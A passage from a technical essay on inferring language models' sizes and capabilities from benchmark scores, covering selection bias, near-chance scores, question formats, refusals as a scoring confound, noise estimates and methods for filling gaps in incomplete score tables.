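Li's own fit also involved selection, because Li first removed open-weight models that refused to answer abnormally often or that later training had damaged. Of the 100 open-weight models of known size in the full results, seven score like models with about a seventh of their parameters or fewer. These include Hermes 3 405B, MiniMax M1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with thinking turned off. The next-lowest models score like ones about a quarter of their size. Given that gap, the seven are presumably the ones Li removed.

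In a separate analysis of 100 open-weight models, Li reports a slope of 14.9 points and an R² of only 0.815. Restoring the seven models to the calibration would raise the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 4.7 trillion to roughly 8 trillion parameters, which is a large change for so few models but still within Li's 90% range.

All seven have at least 80 billion parameters, so removing them steepens the line, just as omitting weak large models did in the eight-model example. Li's reasons are sensible, since a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it has stored, but the exclusions depended partly on the results. Because Li published the scores, anyone who disagrees can put the models back, which readers of vendor-published tables can't do.

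Li also dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because they broke the rule that larger landmark models must answer whatever smaller ones can. Li explains that such questions tend to have ambiguous answers. That is often true, but a large model can also lack a fact that a smaller one learned from different training data. Dropping those cases makes the scores follow size more closely than they would on a random sample of obscure facts.

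The landmark models also have unusual scores. Qwen 2.5 0.5B got 94% on the first tier and 15% on the second, because Li put questions it could answer in the first tier and questions it couldn't in the tiers above. SmolLM2-360M, a slightly smaller model, got 82% and 54%. Five of the six landmarks are in the calibration. Leaving each one out in turn barely changes the fit, but doesn't remove their influence on how the questions were sorted into tiers. Li leaves Google's Gemini 3 models out of the main list of size estimates because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the landmark for the sixth tier and scored 94% on it.

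### Earlier and current uniform evaluations

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), published by Percy Liang and colleagues in 2022, ran one set of tests on many developers' models before Li's test did. Developers had each been choosing which tests to report, so most combinations of model and test had no reported result. HELM provided results for most combinations, all measured under the same conditions.

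In 2023, Stella Biderman and colleagues released the Pythia suite, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order. This was meant to let researchers study the effect of size without the usual differences between developers, including differences in training data. But a line fitted to one family doesn't show how much models of equal size vary across the industry, and an estimate for a closed model has to account for that variation.

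Two uniform evaluations can still differ. Gu and colleagues note that HELM gave models no worked examples on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while the Hugging Face leaderboard gave them ten. They add that most developers follow neither setup when they report on their own models.

Several projects from 2025 and 2026, including Nikolić's text-prediction test, evaluated many models under the same conditions, usually for a narrower purpose. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and ETH Zürich ran two popular benchmarks on 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, compares them with rivals under a published standard that specifies the prompts, worked examples and scoring. Li's calibration covers the widest size range of these projects, and its largest model is about 12,000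 times the size of its smallest.

### When small models fail the format

A test given under identical conditions can still measure different things in small and large models. A multiple-choice question normally lists the options and asks for a letter. A small model may have learned the fact but not how to match it to a letter, and its score will then be near chance.

Gu and colleagues compared this format with an older one called cloze, in which the prompt doesn't list the answer options. The researcher places each answer after the question in turn and checks which one has the highest probability under the model, after adjusting for length or for how common the wording is. The team tested 15 base models (models without further training to follow instructions) with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

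On ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight of the 15 models scored close to chance when they had to pick a letter but above chance in the cloze format. Strong models did better with letters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze. The same change can happen within one model during training. OLMo-7B-0424 stayed at chance on the lettered version of MMLU for about the first 400 billion training tokens, while its cloze score was already informative.

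Some near-chance scores on MMLU reflect the question format. Pythia-1B scored 31.1% in the cloze format, more than the 26.0% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for a version of GPT-3 with 13 times as many parameters. The difference in format probably explains much of the gap.

Gu and colleagues propose running both formats on every model and keeping the better score, a standard they call OLMES. This gives small models a fair chance, but it lets luck raise scores slightly. If a model only guesses, the better of two independent scores on ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions will average about 0.7 points above chance.

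Switching from one format to the other is a more serious problem for a scaling fit. Under the OLMES rule, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 54.2% on ARC-Challenge with cloze, and the 13-billion version scored 67.3% with letters, a gap of 13.1 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which used cloze for both, the gap was only 6.3 points. If the aim is to measure knowledge alone, a line through the OLMES scores would therefore be too steep where the models change format.

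The OLMo 2 report follows the two-format rule for most multiple-choice tests but runs MMLU only with letters, because all the models it compares do much better that way. This saves computing time and doesn't harm those comparisons. But a 135-million-parameter model added later under the same conditions would probably score near chance, regardless of how much of the material it had learned.

IKP avoids the issue because its questions have no options, so a small model has to understand the question and produce a short answer but doesn't have to match that answer to a letter. But the content of the test changes with difficulty. The first tier is mostly general knowledge, while 43% of the questions in the top three tiers are about computer scientists. The scores of the smallest models therefore depend on questions about topics like capitals and famous composers, and differences between the largest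 models depend heavily on how much computer science was in their training data.

### When newer models have practised the task

Models can also differ in how well their training prepared them for a particular kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such preparation "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A developer might, for example, include question-and-answer exercises in the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. This is different from cheating, where the model has seen the actual test questions.

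These are the 56 models from the Max Planck Institute and ETH Zürich. The researchers tested all of them in the same way on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and fitted this formula to the scores:

s = r + α · max(0, log C − e) + θ · W

Here r is the chance level, and C is the computing power used in training, which they estimate as six times the number of parameters times the amount of training text. The point on the logarithmic scale where scores start to rise is e. Below it, the "max" term is zero, so an older model should score exactly at chance. W is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same computing power.

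The newer models' advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers suspected that it came from more practice, so they gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. The R² of the fits also rose, from 0.943 to 0.989 on MMLU and from 0.901 to 0.958 on GSM8K.

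Many older models that had scored at chance level gained more than ten points, while the newer ones improved little. As a check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took only the older models and gave some copies the extra training. The trained copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the newer models' advantage. When all the copies then received the same training, the difference disappeared again.

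The format experiments fit the same explanation. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in the cloze format, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options. Memorized test questions probably don't explain this difference, because only the format had changed.

This is a strong objection to relying on uniform testing alone. All 56 models were given the same tests under the same conditions, and no developer chose which scores to publish, but the scores still reflected practice as well as ability. If the larger models in a sample are also newer, as they tend to be in Li's, their extra practice will make the fitted line too steep.

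The remedy works, and it also helps with studying small models. After the extra training, scores start to rise at much smaller sizes, so fewer models score at chance. But every model has to be trained, which takes far more compute than asking it questions, and outsiders usually can't give a closed model the same training as an open one.

Li chose questions on which practice should help less. General practice can make a model better at multiple-choice questions, but it won't teach the model when Eliot, Maine was founded. To test this, Li added release date to the fit for 100 open-weight models. At a given size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% range from −0.04 to 0.33. Under the "densing law", a claim that the size needed for a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months, the gain should have been about 1.3 points a month.

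Sturb and LawrenceC checked the same result on the first version of IKP. It held up when they allowed for differences between developers, removed the thinking versions of models and left out the open-weight landmarks. Without the six smallest models, the trend in Li's current scores is a little stronger, at 0.20 points a month, but still not clearly different from zero. Practice might help a model recall obscure facts somewhat, but it would have to help much less than it does on MMLU or GSM8K.

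### When large models refuse to answer

IKP has more trouble with refusals. A model that knows a fact but declines to state it gets the same score as a model that doesn't know it. The results for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, all without thinking, show how much this can matter:

| Model | Overall score | Estimated parameters | Tier 5 correct | Tier 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
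| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion | 72% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion | 77% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion | 59% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 41% | 4% |

Li concludes that the later Opus versions refuse more often, and that their falling size estimates are not evidence of shrinking models. Taken literally, the estimates imply that the last two releases cut the model to less than a fifth of its size. But the share of wrong answers on the fifth tier also fell, while the share of answers that were neither right nor wrong, almost all of them refusals, grew from about 16% for Opus 4.6 to about 55% for Opus 4.8.

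The contrast is even starker between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 72.6% overall and refused 15% of fifth-tier questions, and Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 51.1% and refused 85%. When the older model answered those questions, it was right 77% of the time, so it wasn't merely guessing. This doesn't prove that Sonnet 4 has the same knowledge, because it could be smaller or trained on different data.

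Claude Opus 4.1 gives more direct evidence, because the same model can be compared with and without thinking. It scored 25% on the fifth tier without thinking and 71% with it. Thinking can't add the founding year of a town to a model's parameters, so the knowledge must already have been there. Yet turning on thinking raises the size estimate from about 100 billion to 847 billion parameters. Thinking doesn't reliably improve scores, though. It raised Opus 4.7's overall score by only two points and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 11.

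These cases make it hard to decide what "identical conditions" should mean. If Li had tested every model only without thinking, the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro would have been 181 billion parameters. With thinking, the estimate is 2.2 trillion, much closer to the true 1.6 trillion. Li tests models both ways where possible and uses the higher score for the leading closed models. Li also runs every model once with temperature, the randomness setting, at zero. Sturb and LawrenceC note that many developers of reasoning models advise against that setting, so even a uniform rule can put some models at a disadvantage.

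Small models tend to guess rather than decline to answer. When Google's smaller Gemma models miss a question in the three hardest tiers, they give a wrong answer 89% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 11% for Claude models. Guessing can raise a small model's score by a few points, but declining to answer can lower a large model's score by many. Li therefore describes the estimates for models that refuse heavily as lower bounds.

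The questions about researchers end with an instruction for the model to say so if it doesn't know the person, which makes a cautious model more likely to refuse. Asking for a best guess instead should recover some of the knowledge that refusals hide, though it would also produce more lucky guesses. Subtracting points for wrong answers would raise the estimates for cautious models relative to those for confident guessers, but that scoring method is disputed.

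Published benchmark tables can contain the same distortions but rarely include enough detail for readers to find them. Li could trace the falling Opus scores to refusals because IKP records refusals separately from wrong answers for every model and tier.

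## The case for leaving near-chance scores out

Some researchers would leave the weakest models out of a scaling fit even if they had every score. They argue that a test measures ability only within a certain range, and that a score at chance shows a model is below that range but not how far below. On this view, including such scores adds noise to the fit and almost no information about how ability changes with model size.

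When Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fit scores against training compute in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they drop every run that scores less than 5 points above chance, because they found that low scores vary more and disturb the fit. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the successors to OLMo 2, likewise starts from the premise that a benchmark can guide development decisions only across a certain range of scale and ability.

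### How far luck can move a score

Suppose a model has probability p of answering each question correctly. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average is p, and the average of the squares is also p, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. The variance for one question is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the score is

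SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At the chance level this gives very different results for different tests:

| Test | Questions | Chance level | Standard error at chance | Chance plus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 25% | 3.1 points | 31.2% |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 25% | 0.37 points | 25.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | about 10% | 0.27 points | 10.5% |

A score of 28% on GPQA Diamond is within one standard error of chance, and a model that only guesses would do at least that well about one time in six. On MMLU, the same score is eight standard errors above chance. On MMLU-Pro, even 15% is clearly better than guessing. Some of its questions have fewer than ten options, which raises the chance level a little, but even if chance were 12%, a score of 15% would be ten standard errors above it.

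A score can also be distinguishable from guessing and still be useless for a scaling fit. Two of the small GPT-3 models scored about 26% on MMLU, more than two standard errors above chance, but correcting for guessing implies that they knew little more than 1% of the answers.

Open-answer tests need separate treatment because the formula gives an error of zero at p = 0, which is too low. A model that could answer 0.3% of such questions would still get none of 1,000 right about one time in twenty. But random answers to these questions are almost never right, so a score of 1%, or ten right out of 1,000, can hardly be luck and is evidence of some knowledge.

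The formula accounts only for luck on individual questions, but scores also vary during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved as it trains. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge scores varied over a range of 1.7 points.

Yes-or-no questions can be much worse. The Olmo team dropped the yes-or-no test BoolQ because models usually swung between favoring the more common answer and the less common one. If 60% of the correct answers were "yes", a model that switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would drop from 60% to 40%. That 20-point drop is far larger than the standard error, which the formula puts at less than one point for 3,000 questions.

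### Why the flat part of the curve is hard to read

To turn a score into a size estimate, a reader has to divide the error in the score by the slope of the curve:

error in log₁₀(size) ≈ SE / slope

On the flat part the slope approaches zero, so the error in size grows without limit. The S-curve constructed earlier, which rises from 25% to 95%, shows how quickly this happens. The last two columns give one standard error as a factor in model size, for a short test and a long one:

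| Model size | Expected score | Slope per tenfold increase | Error with 198 questions | Error with 14,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 60.0% | 35.0 points | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| 3.2 billion | 33.3% | 14.7 points | 1.7 | 1.06 |
| 1 billion | 28.3% | 6.3 points | 3.2 | 1.15 |
| 316 million | 26.3% | 2.5 points | 18 | 1.4 |
| 100 million | 25.5% | 0.9 points | over 2,000 | 2.5 |

A model helps locate the curve along the size axis in proportion to the squared ratio of the curve's slope at that model's size to the standard error of its score. By that measure, one 32-billion-parameter model helps as much as about 1,100 models with 100 million parameters. It makes sense to spend a limited testing budget on models in the middle of the range.

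The table also shows that the argument is much stronger for a short test than for a long one. With 14,000 questions, a score of 28.3% locates a model on this curve quite precisely, even though it is only 3 points above chance. However, these figures leave out the differences between models of the same size, which adding questions does not reduce.

### Who filters, and by what rule

Most published filtering rules remove tests rather than models. Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* describes a search for tests in nine languages that would be informative early in training. The team trained 49 models with about 1.5 billion parameters each and ran 185 tests on them. They wanted scores that rose during training, varied little between runs, ranked models consistently and were above chance. About half of the tests failed, leaving 96.

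The requirement to beat chance excludes tests that could pass the team's noise check even though every model is guessing. For that check, they divided the average score by its standard deviation across training runs and aimed for a ratio above 20. A model that guesses on four-option questions averages about 25%, so a standard deviation of 1 point gives it a ratio of 25.

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) used a later version of these criteria and kept 84 of 197 tests. It excluded near-random scores because they cannot show which training dataset is better. It also set every score below chance to zero when averaging results. This slightly favors models that guess, because it removes their unlucky scores but keeps their lucky ones. On a 198-question test, models that only guess would average 1.6% after this correction instead of zero.

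Heineman and colleagues measured how much an uninformative test worsens the choice of training data. Developers often train small models on several datasets and choose the dataset whose model scores best, hoping that large models would rank the datasets in the same order. Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs that small and large models rank the same way. The researchers compared decision accuracy with a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and the noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints. Both are divided by the average score.

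The study used models trained on 25 datasets. In the table, the ratio comes from 1-billion-parameter models, and decision accuracy measures how well 150-million-parameter models predict the ranking of the 1-billion-parameter ones. The last column gives the relative error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's score from small models.

| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Prediction error |
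|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 93% | 5.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89% | 4.3% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 51% | 11.9% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 46% | 38.6% |

A coin toss would give a decision accuracy of 50%, so the two mathematics tests were useless for choosing a dataset at this scale. Their ratios are consistent with this, because 25 models that differed only by noise would still show a gap between the best and the worst of about four times the noise's standard deviation. Across the benchmarks in the study, the ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy.

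The same team also filtered subjects within a single test, MMLU. Decision accuracy was 2.6% higher with only the 16 subjects that had the best ratios than with all 57. A separate audit had found 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors, and half of those subjects were among the 20 with the worst ratios. A low ratio can therefore reflect bad questions as well as weak models.

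*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) predicts large models' scores from those of small models. It excludes BoolQ and the common-sense test Winogrande because their results were noisier.

Krajewski and colleagues come closest to the practice at issue here, because they remove individual models from a fit. Working at Apple, they ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and used 12 benchmarks. They corrected multiple-choice scores for guessing and fitted the formula

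−ln(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is the corrected score, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line, but near-chance scores fare badly in the process. At a corrected score of zero or below, the logarithm does not exist. Just above zero, small errors become large ones. On a 198-question test, the error after both logarithms is about seven times as large at a corrected score of 1% as at 50%.

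Dropping only the runs that the formula cannot handle removes near-chance models with unlucky scores but keeps those with lucky ones. Requiring scores to exceed chance by a set margin removes most of both. With the 5-point margin, the Apple team fitted runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs (arithmetic operations in training) and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2.0 points.

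The margin varied. When fitting a more flexible curve, the team kept every run that scored above chance, because the low scores helped locate the bottom of the curve. For LBPP, a programming test on which all their models did poorly, they lowered the margin to 2 points so that enough runs remained. They write that fits can be brittle below a certain amount of compute, which differs between tests, and that future studies should state their threshold.

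The team also chose benchmarks partly by their results. When they trained models on C4, a collection of web text, the models stayed at chance on code and mathematics. The team then fitted curves to the eight benchmarks on which scores rose more than 10 points above chance. The fits were good, but a forecaster can't use them to estimate how likely a benchmark is to scale predictably before anyone has seen its scores.

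Lourie and colleagues report less favorable results because they count the failures. On 28 of the 46 tasks in their data, scores fell as models got better, changed direction, followed no clear trend, were too noisy, or stayed low and then shot up. Leaving out near-chance scores should help with the last group, where the flat stretch spoils a straight-line fit, but it would not help with tasks on which better models score worse.

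Filtering out near-chance scores can hide a scaling trend because it narrows the range of the models' pretraining losses. Lourie and colleagues found that BoolQ appeared to have no trend in one set of models because the models were too similar in pretraining loss. The trend was visible in another set with a wider range.

### Dropping by size and dropping by score

Near-chance scores come mostly from small models, so a researcher could remove them by setting a minimum size or a minimum score. If all the models follow the curve closely, the choice hardly matters. The Apple team trained its models with one recipe, and the scores in its fits typically lie about 1 point from the curve. A cutoff 5 points above chance therefore removes nearly every run below some level of compute and few above it.

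A table of models from many developers has much more scatter, so a cut-off on score flattens the line, as it did in the eight-model example. Applying the Apple team's rule to such a table would introduce the same bias that makes missing scores a problem.

The 5-point margin is also stricter on some tests than on others. On GPQA Diamond, it is only 1.6 standard errors, so about one in twenty models that guess would clear it. Those models would average about 31%, the score the S-curve predicts for a model with roughly 2 billion parameters, whatever their real size. On MMLU, 5 points is almost 14 standard errors, and the rule would discard scores like the 28.3% that placed a 1-billion-parameter model so accurately. A margin of two or three standard errors would adjust for the length of the test, but it would still select models by their scores.

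A size limit avoids that problem only if the researcher sets it before looking at the scores. Otherwise it is easy to pick the limit that produces the neatest line. The Olmo team could choose in advance because they had looked for the scale at which each test became informative. They used 25 small models from an earlier scaling project and 70 open-weight models, which together covered 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOPs. They then built one set of tests, with a finer measure than accuracy, for experiments below about 1 billion parameters and another for larger models. A reader who has only a vendor's table cannot run such a pilot study, but could use results from other models on the same test instead.

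### What a floor score can still tell

A score at chance puts an upper limit on a model's size, or on its ability if the size is known. On the S-curve, a model with more than about 1.8 billion parameters would score 25% or less on a 198-question test less than 5% of the time. With 14,000 questions, the limit falls to about 135 million parameters. The error in the table above is very large for the smallest models because their scores set no lower limit on size, but the upper limit is still usable.

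When the sizes are known and the curve is not, the same reasoning limits the curve. If a 1-billion-parameter model scores at chance on a long test, the curve can't have risen far by that size. The models higher up may leave this open. With size in place of compute, A = 4.9 and α = 0.55, the Apple team's formula comes within about a point of the S-curve at all five sizes where the S-curve is above 40%. Lower down they separate:

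| Model size | S-curve | Apple team's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.3% | 25.6% |
| 3.2 billion | 33.3% | 30.6% |

The gap of 2.7 points is about seven standard errors on a test with 14,000 questions, so near-chance scores could show which curve is right. On a test with 198 questions, it is less than one standard error. The choice of curve also matters at high scores, where 94% corresponds to 4.1 trillion parameters on the S-curve and about 1.7 trillion under the formula. However, a formula that describes small models well may still be wrong about large ones. If the models come from many developers, it would also take several small ones to tell which curve is right.

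Krajewski and colleagues needed near-chance scores to find the chance level for their correction. They trained ten tiny models with less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs each and averaged their scores. The average was 29.1% on ARC-Easy and 21.5% on ARC-Challenge, although random guessing would give about 25% on both. In the cloze format, a model picks the wording to which it assigns the highest probability, which apparently differs slightly from picking at random. Without the tiny models, a researcher would mistake a 29% on ARC-Easy for a small sign of knowledge. The team left such scores out when fitting the slope but used them to set the floor, which is better than ignoring them.

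### Reporting a score and then leaving it out

The reasons for leaving near-chance scores out of a fit don't justify leaving them out of a published table. The Apple team released its full results, including the scores it excluded from its fits. Other researchers can therefore change the margin from 5 points to 2, or replace it with a limit on compute, and see whether the curve changes, which they couldn't do if the scores were unpublished.

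Publishing a score at chance also lets readers see why the model is missing from the fit, which they can't tell from a blank entry. They know that someone ran the test and that the model scored low, so they can treat it as censored.

Very low scores are fairly common in published tables. *Olmo 3* includes results on a set of LeetCode programming problems, where the team's own 32-billion-parameter model scored 2.0% and a rival with 24 billion parameters scored 0.0%. It also lists a score of 0.0% for IBM's Granite 3.3 8B on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. The same model scored 48.5% on MBPP, another test of short Python programs, and 22.3% on a version of HumanEval in other programming languages, so the zero is more likely due to how the model formatted its answers than to a lack of ability. Readers can suspect this only because the team published the zero.

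## The case for using incomplete tables and estimating the gaps

Few people can afford to test every model on every benchmark. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) cites a figure of 4,200 GPU hours to run one 176-billion-parameter model through the HELM benchmark suite (a GPU is the kind of chip that runs most AI models). The number of benchmarks has also grown. According to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), the release reports for the models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 list 40 and 43 benchmarks.

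Some researchers therefore keep the incomplete tables and use statistics to estimate the missing scores. They argue that scores on different tests are strongly related. A model that does well at competition mathematics usually does well at programming too, so its published mathematics score is evidence about its unpublished programming score.

The simplest way to compare two benchmarks is to use only the models with scores on both, called a matched subset. This discards a lot of data. In Li's comparison with SimpleQA, it left only 10 models. A statistical model can use every published score, even those of AI models that have no test in common.

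### Putting every test on one scale

Ho and colleagues join the records with one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the earlier formulas, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and scores rise faster around that point when α is larger. The fit doesn't use model size, so a researcher can estimate C first and then plot it against size or training compute.

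Models that have taken both an easy test and a hard one make it possible to compare models that have taken only one of them. Suppose a small model scores 30% on the easy test, a large model scores 60% on the hard one, and a medium-sized model scores 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one. For simplicity, let both slopes be 1 and the easy test's difficulty be 0. Solving the formula for capability gives C = D + ln(s/(1 − s)), so the small model's capability is −0.85 and the medium model's is 2.20. The medium model's 10% on the hard test then puts that test's difficulty at 4.39, which puts the large model's capability at 4.80. For the two missing scores, the formula predicts about 0.5% for the small model on the hard test and 99% for the large model on the easy one.

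The real fit works the same way with many more links. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, covering about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and used them to estimate 253 numbers. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave all predictions unchanged, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0. They also set its slope to 1.

A common scale is attractive for studying small models. Ho and colleagues note that GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Easier tests can separate them. On the common scale, a near-chance score on a hard test does little harm as long as the model also has informative scores on easier ones.

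Ho and colleagues also used the capability scale for scaling fits. Within a family of models trained in the same way, ten times as much training compute added about 0.41 units of capability for Meta's LLaMA, 0.46 for LLaMA 2 and 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1. Only these three families, with four models each, had enough data. The researchers could not explain the low figure for LLaMA 3.1.

### What can go wrong with the links

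Bias in the published scores can carry over to a common scale. In the example above, suppose that the medium model is unusually good at the hard test. Typical models with 90% on the easy test get only 5% on the hard one, but their developers didn't publish those scores. The hard test's true difficulty is then 5.14 and the large model's capability is 5.55. Because the fit links the two tests only through the medium model, it underestimates the gap between the large and small models by 12%. Omitting low scores compresses the capability scale here, much as it flattened the line in the eight-model example.

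Floor scores can push a difficulty estimate in the opposite direction. Ho and colleagues warn that few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data comes from the flat part of the curve and the tests probably look harder than they are. These estimates are also very uncertain. For example, if two models with capabilities of 2.0 and 2.5 score 2% and 4% on a new test, the formula gives it a difficulty of 4.7. If the second model had scored 3%, the difficulty would be 6.7, which is higher by about three and a half years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate for the best models.

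To make the links stronger, they dropped every model with three or fewer scores. Changing this minimum gave similar capability estimates, although a lower minimum produced more models with surprisingly high or low estimates. They also repeated the estimate of progress 100 times, removing benchmarks at random each time. The median was 0.54 units a year, close to the original 0.55, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

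These checks are reassuring about the choice of benchmarks, but removing benchmarks at random doesn't simulate a developer withholding low scores. A separate test for selective reporting found no statistically significant sign of it.

The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores as well as the S-curve (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864). The two shapes differ most near the floor and the ceiling, so we can't tell from the fit how scores behave near the floor, where small models are.

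### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains an updated version of this method, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which currently covers 264 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. The current fit, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, estimates a single score and a range of plausible values for each model.

A benchmark's slope also matters. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply, while WeirdML distinguishes models over a wider range.

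Several of the index's rules affect small and weak models. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero, requires at least four scores per model, and excludes models released before 2023 because data on them is sparse. The date limit removes the GPT-3 models, which have some of the few published near-chance MMLU scores.

The methodology page sets a stricter minimum of four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling, although a model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those near zero. This makes sense for estimating capability, since scores at the floor or ceiling provide little information about it, but it selects models partly by their results. A small model that scores at chance on everything except two easy tests is left out of the index, however many scores its developer published.

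When Epoch AI includes near-chance scores in its fit, it raises any below 0.1% to 0.1%, so a model that scored at or below chance is recorded as if its measured score were 0.1%. Treating the score as censored would avoid this.

Of the 59 benchmarks, Epoch AI runs 13 itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. The other 14 rest on developer-reported scores:

- general knowledge and science: MMLU, ARC, OpenBookQA, ScienceQA and TriviaQA
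- common sense and language: HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, LAMBADA, SuperGLUE and Adversarial NLI
- reasoning and mathematics: BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K
- computer security: Cybench

Most of these are old tests that are easy for current models. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that it added them because a wider range of difficulty makes the estimates more precise. It acknowledges that developers may report only their best results, but says its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the problem because they report scores regardless of the outcome.

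That defense is stronger for leading models, which Epoch AI prioritizes, than for small ones. The independent results are mostly for harder tests, on which a small model would often score near zero. Results on the easy tests that could tell small models apart come mostly from developers.

### BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos, of Microsoft Research, predict individual missing scores instead of a single measure of capability. Their method, BenchPress, uses a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which 23.3% of the cells have a score.

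To build the table, they collected the official documents for a few well-known models, added every other model those documents mentioned, and repeated the process until no new models turned up. They then added scores from leaderboards. The table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks but had scores in only 7.6% of its cells. They merged near-duplicates and kept only the models with at least 15 scores and the benchmarks with at least eight.

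A small model released with only a few scores can't meet that requirement. The smallest models of known size in the final table have about 1 billion parameters, so SmolLM2-135M and Gemma 3 270M are missing from it, as they are from vendors' tables.

BenchPress first converts each percentage score to a logit, ln(s/(1 − s)). This spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 on the logit scale, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. The method then puts every benchmark on the same footing by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. On that scale, the predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

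overall average + offset for m + offset for b + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets capture how strong the model is in general and how the benchmark's average compares with the rest. Each model also has two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has two, v₁ and v₂. The products u₁v₁ and u₂v₂ describe what the model is unusually good or bad at. Mathematicians call a table built from two such products "rank 2". BenchPress holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it solves for the models' numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps. Finally, it converts the predictions back to percentages.

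Two products gave the lowest error on hidden scores, and adding more increased the error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked at small blocks of the table with no gaps. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation in each block. The block with the most benchmarks covered 13 benchmarks but only six models, and because it had no gaps, it contained only well-reported models and benchmarks.

When half of each model's known scores were hidden, BenchPress predicted them from the rest of the table with a median error of 4.6 points. Among pairs of models at least five points apart on a benchmark, its predictions put 92.1% in the right order. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide whether an expensive test is worth running.

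A scaling fit needs more precision, especially near the floor. On Li's line, an error about this large doubles or halves the estimate of a model's size. On the S-curve constructed earlier, models with 100 million and 1 billion parameters differ by less than 3 points, so a typical error would hide the difference. BenchPress also doesn't correct for guessing, so it could predict 15% on a four-option test, where random guessing averages 25%.

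Its errors also vary about fortyfold between models. Predictions were worse for models that scored low, had few known scores, lacked a close match in the table or didn't reason before answering. Many of the missing small models fit most or all of these descriptions. Size itself had no clear effect, but only 25 models had a known size.

BenchPress predicts a new model's scores less accurately when fewer of them are known. For 27 recent releases, it used only older models' scores and a few of the new model's own. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score and 4.8 with five. These figures count the known scores as errors of zero, so the errors on the hidden scores alone would be somewhat larger.

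### Hidden scores and unpublished scores

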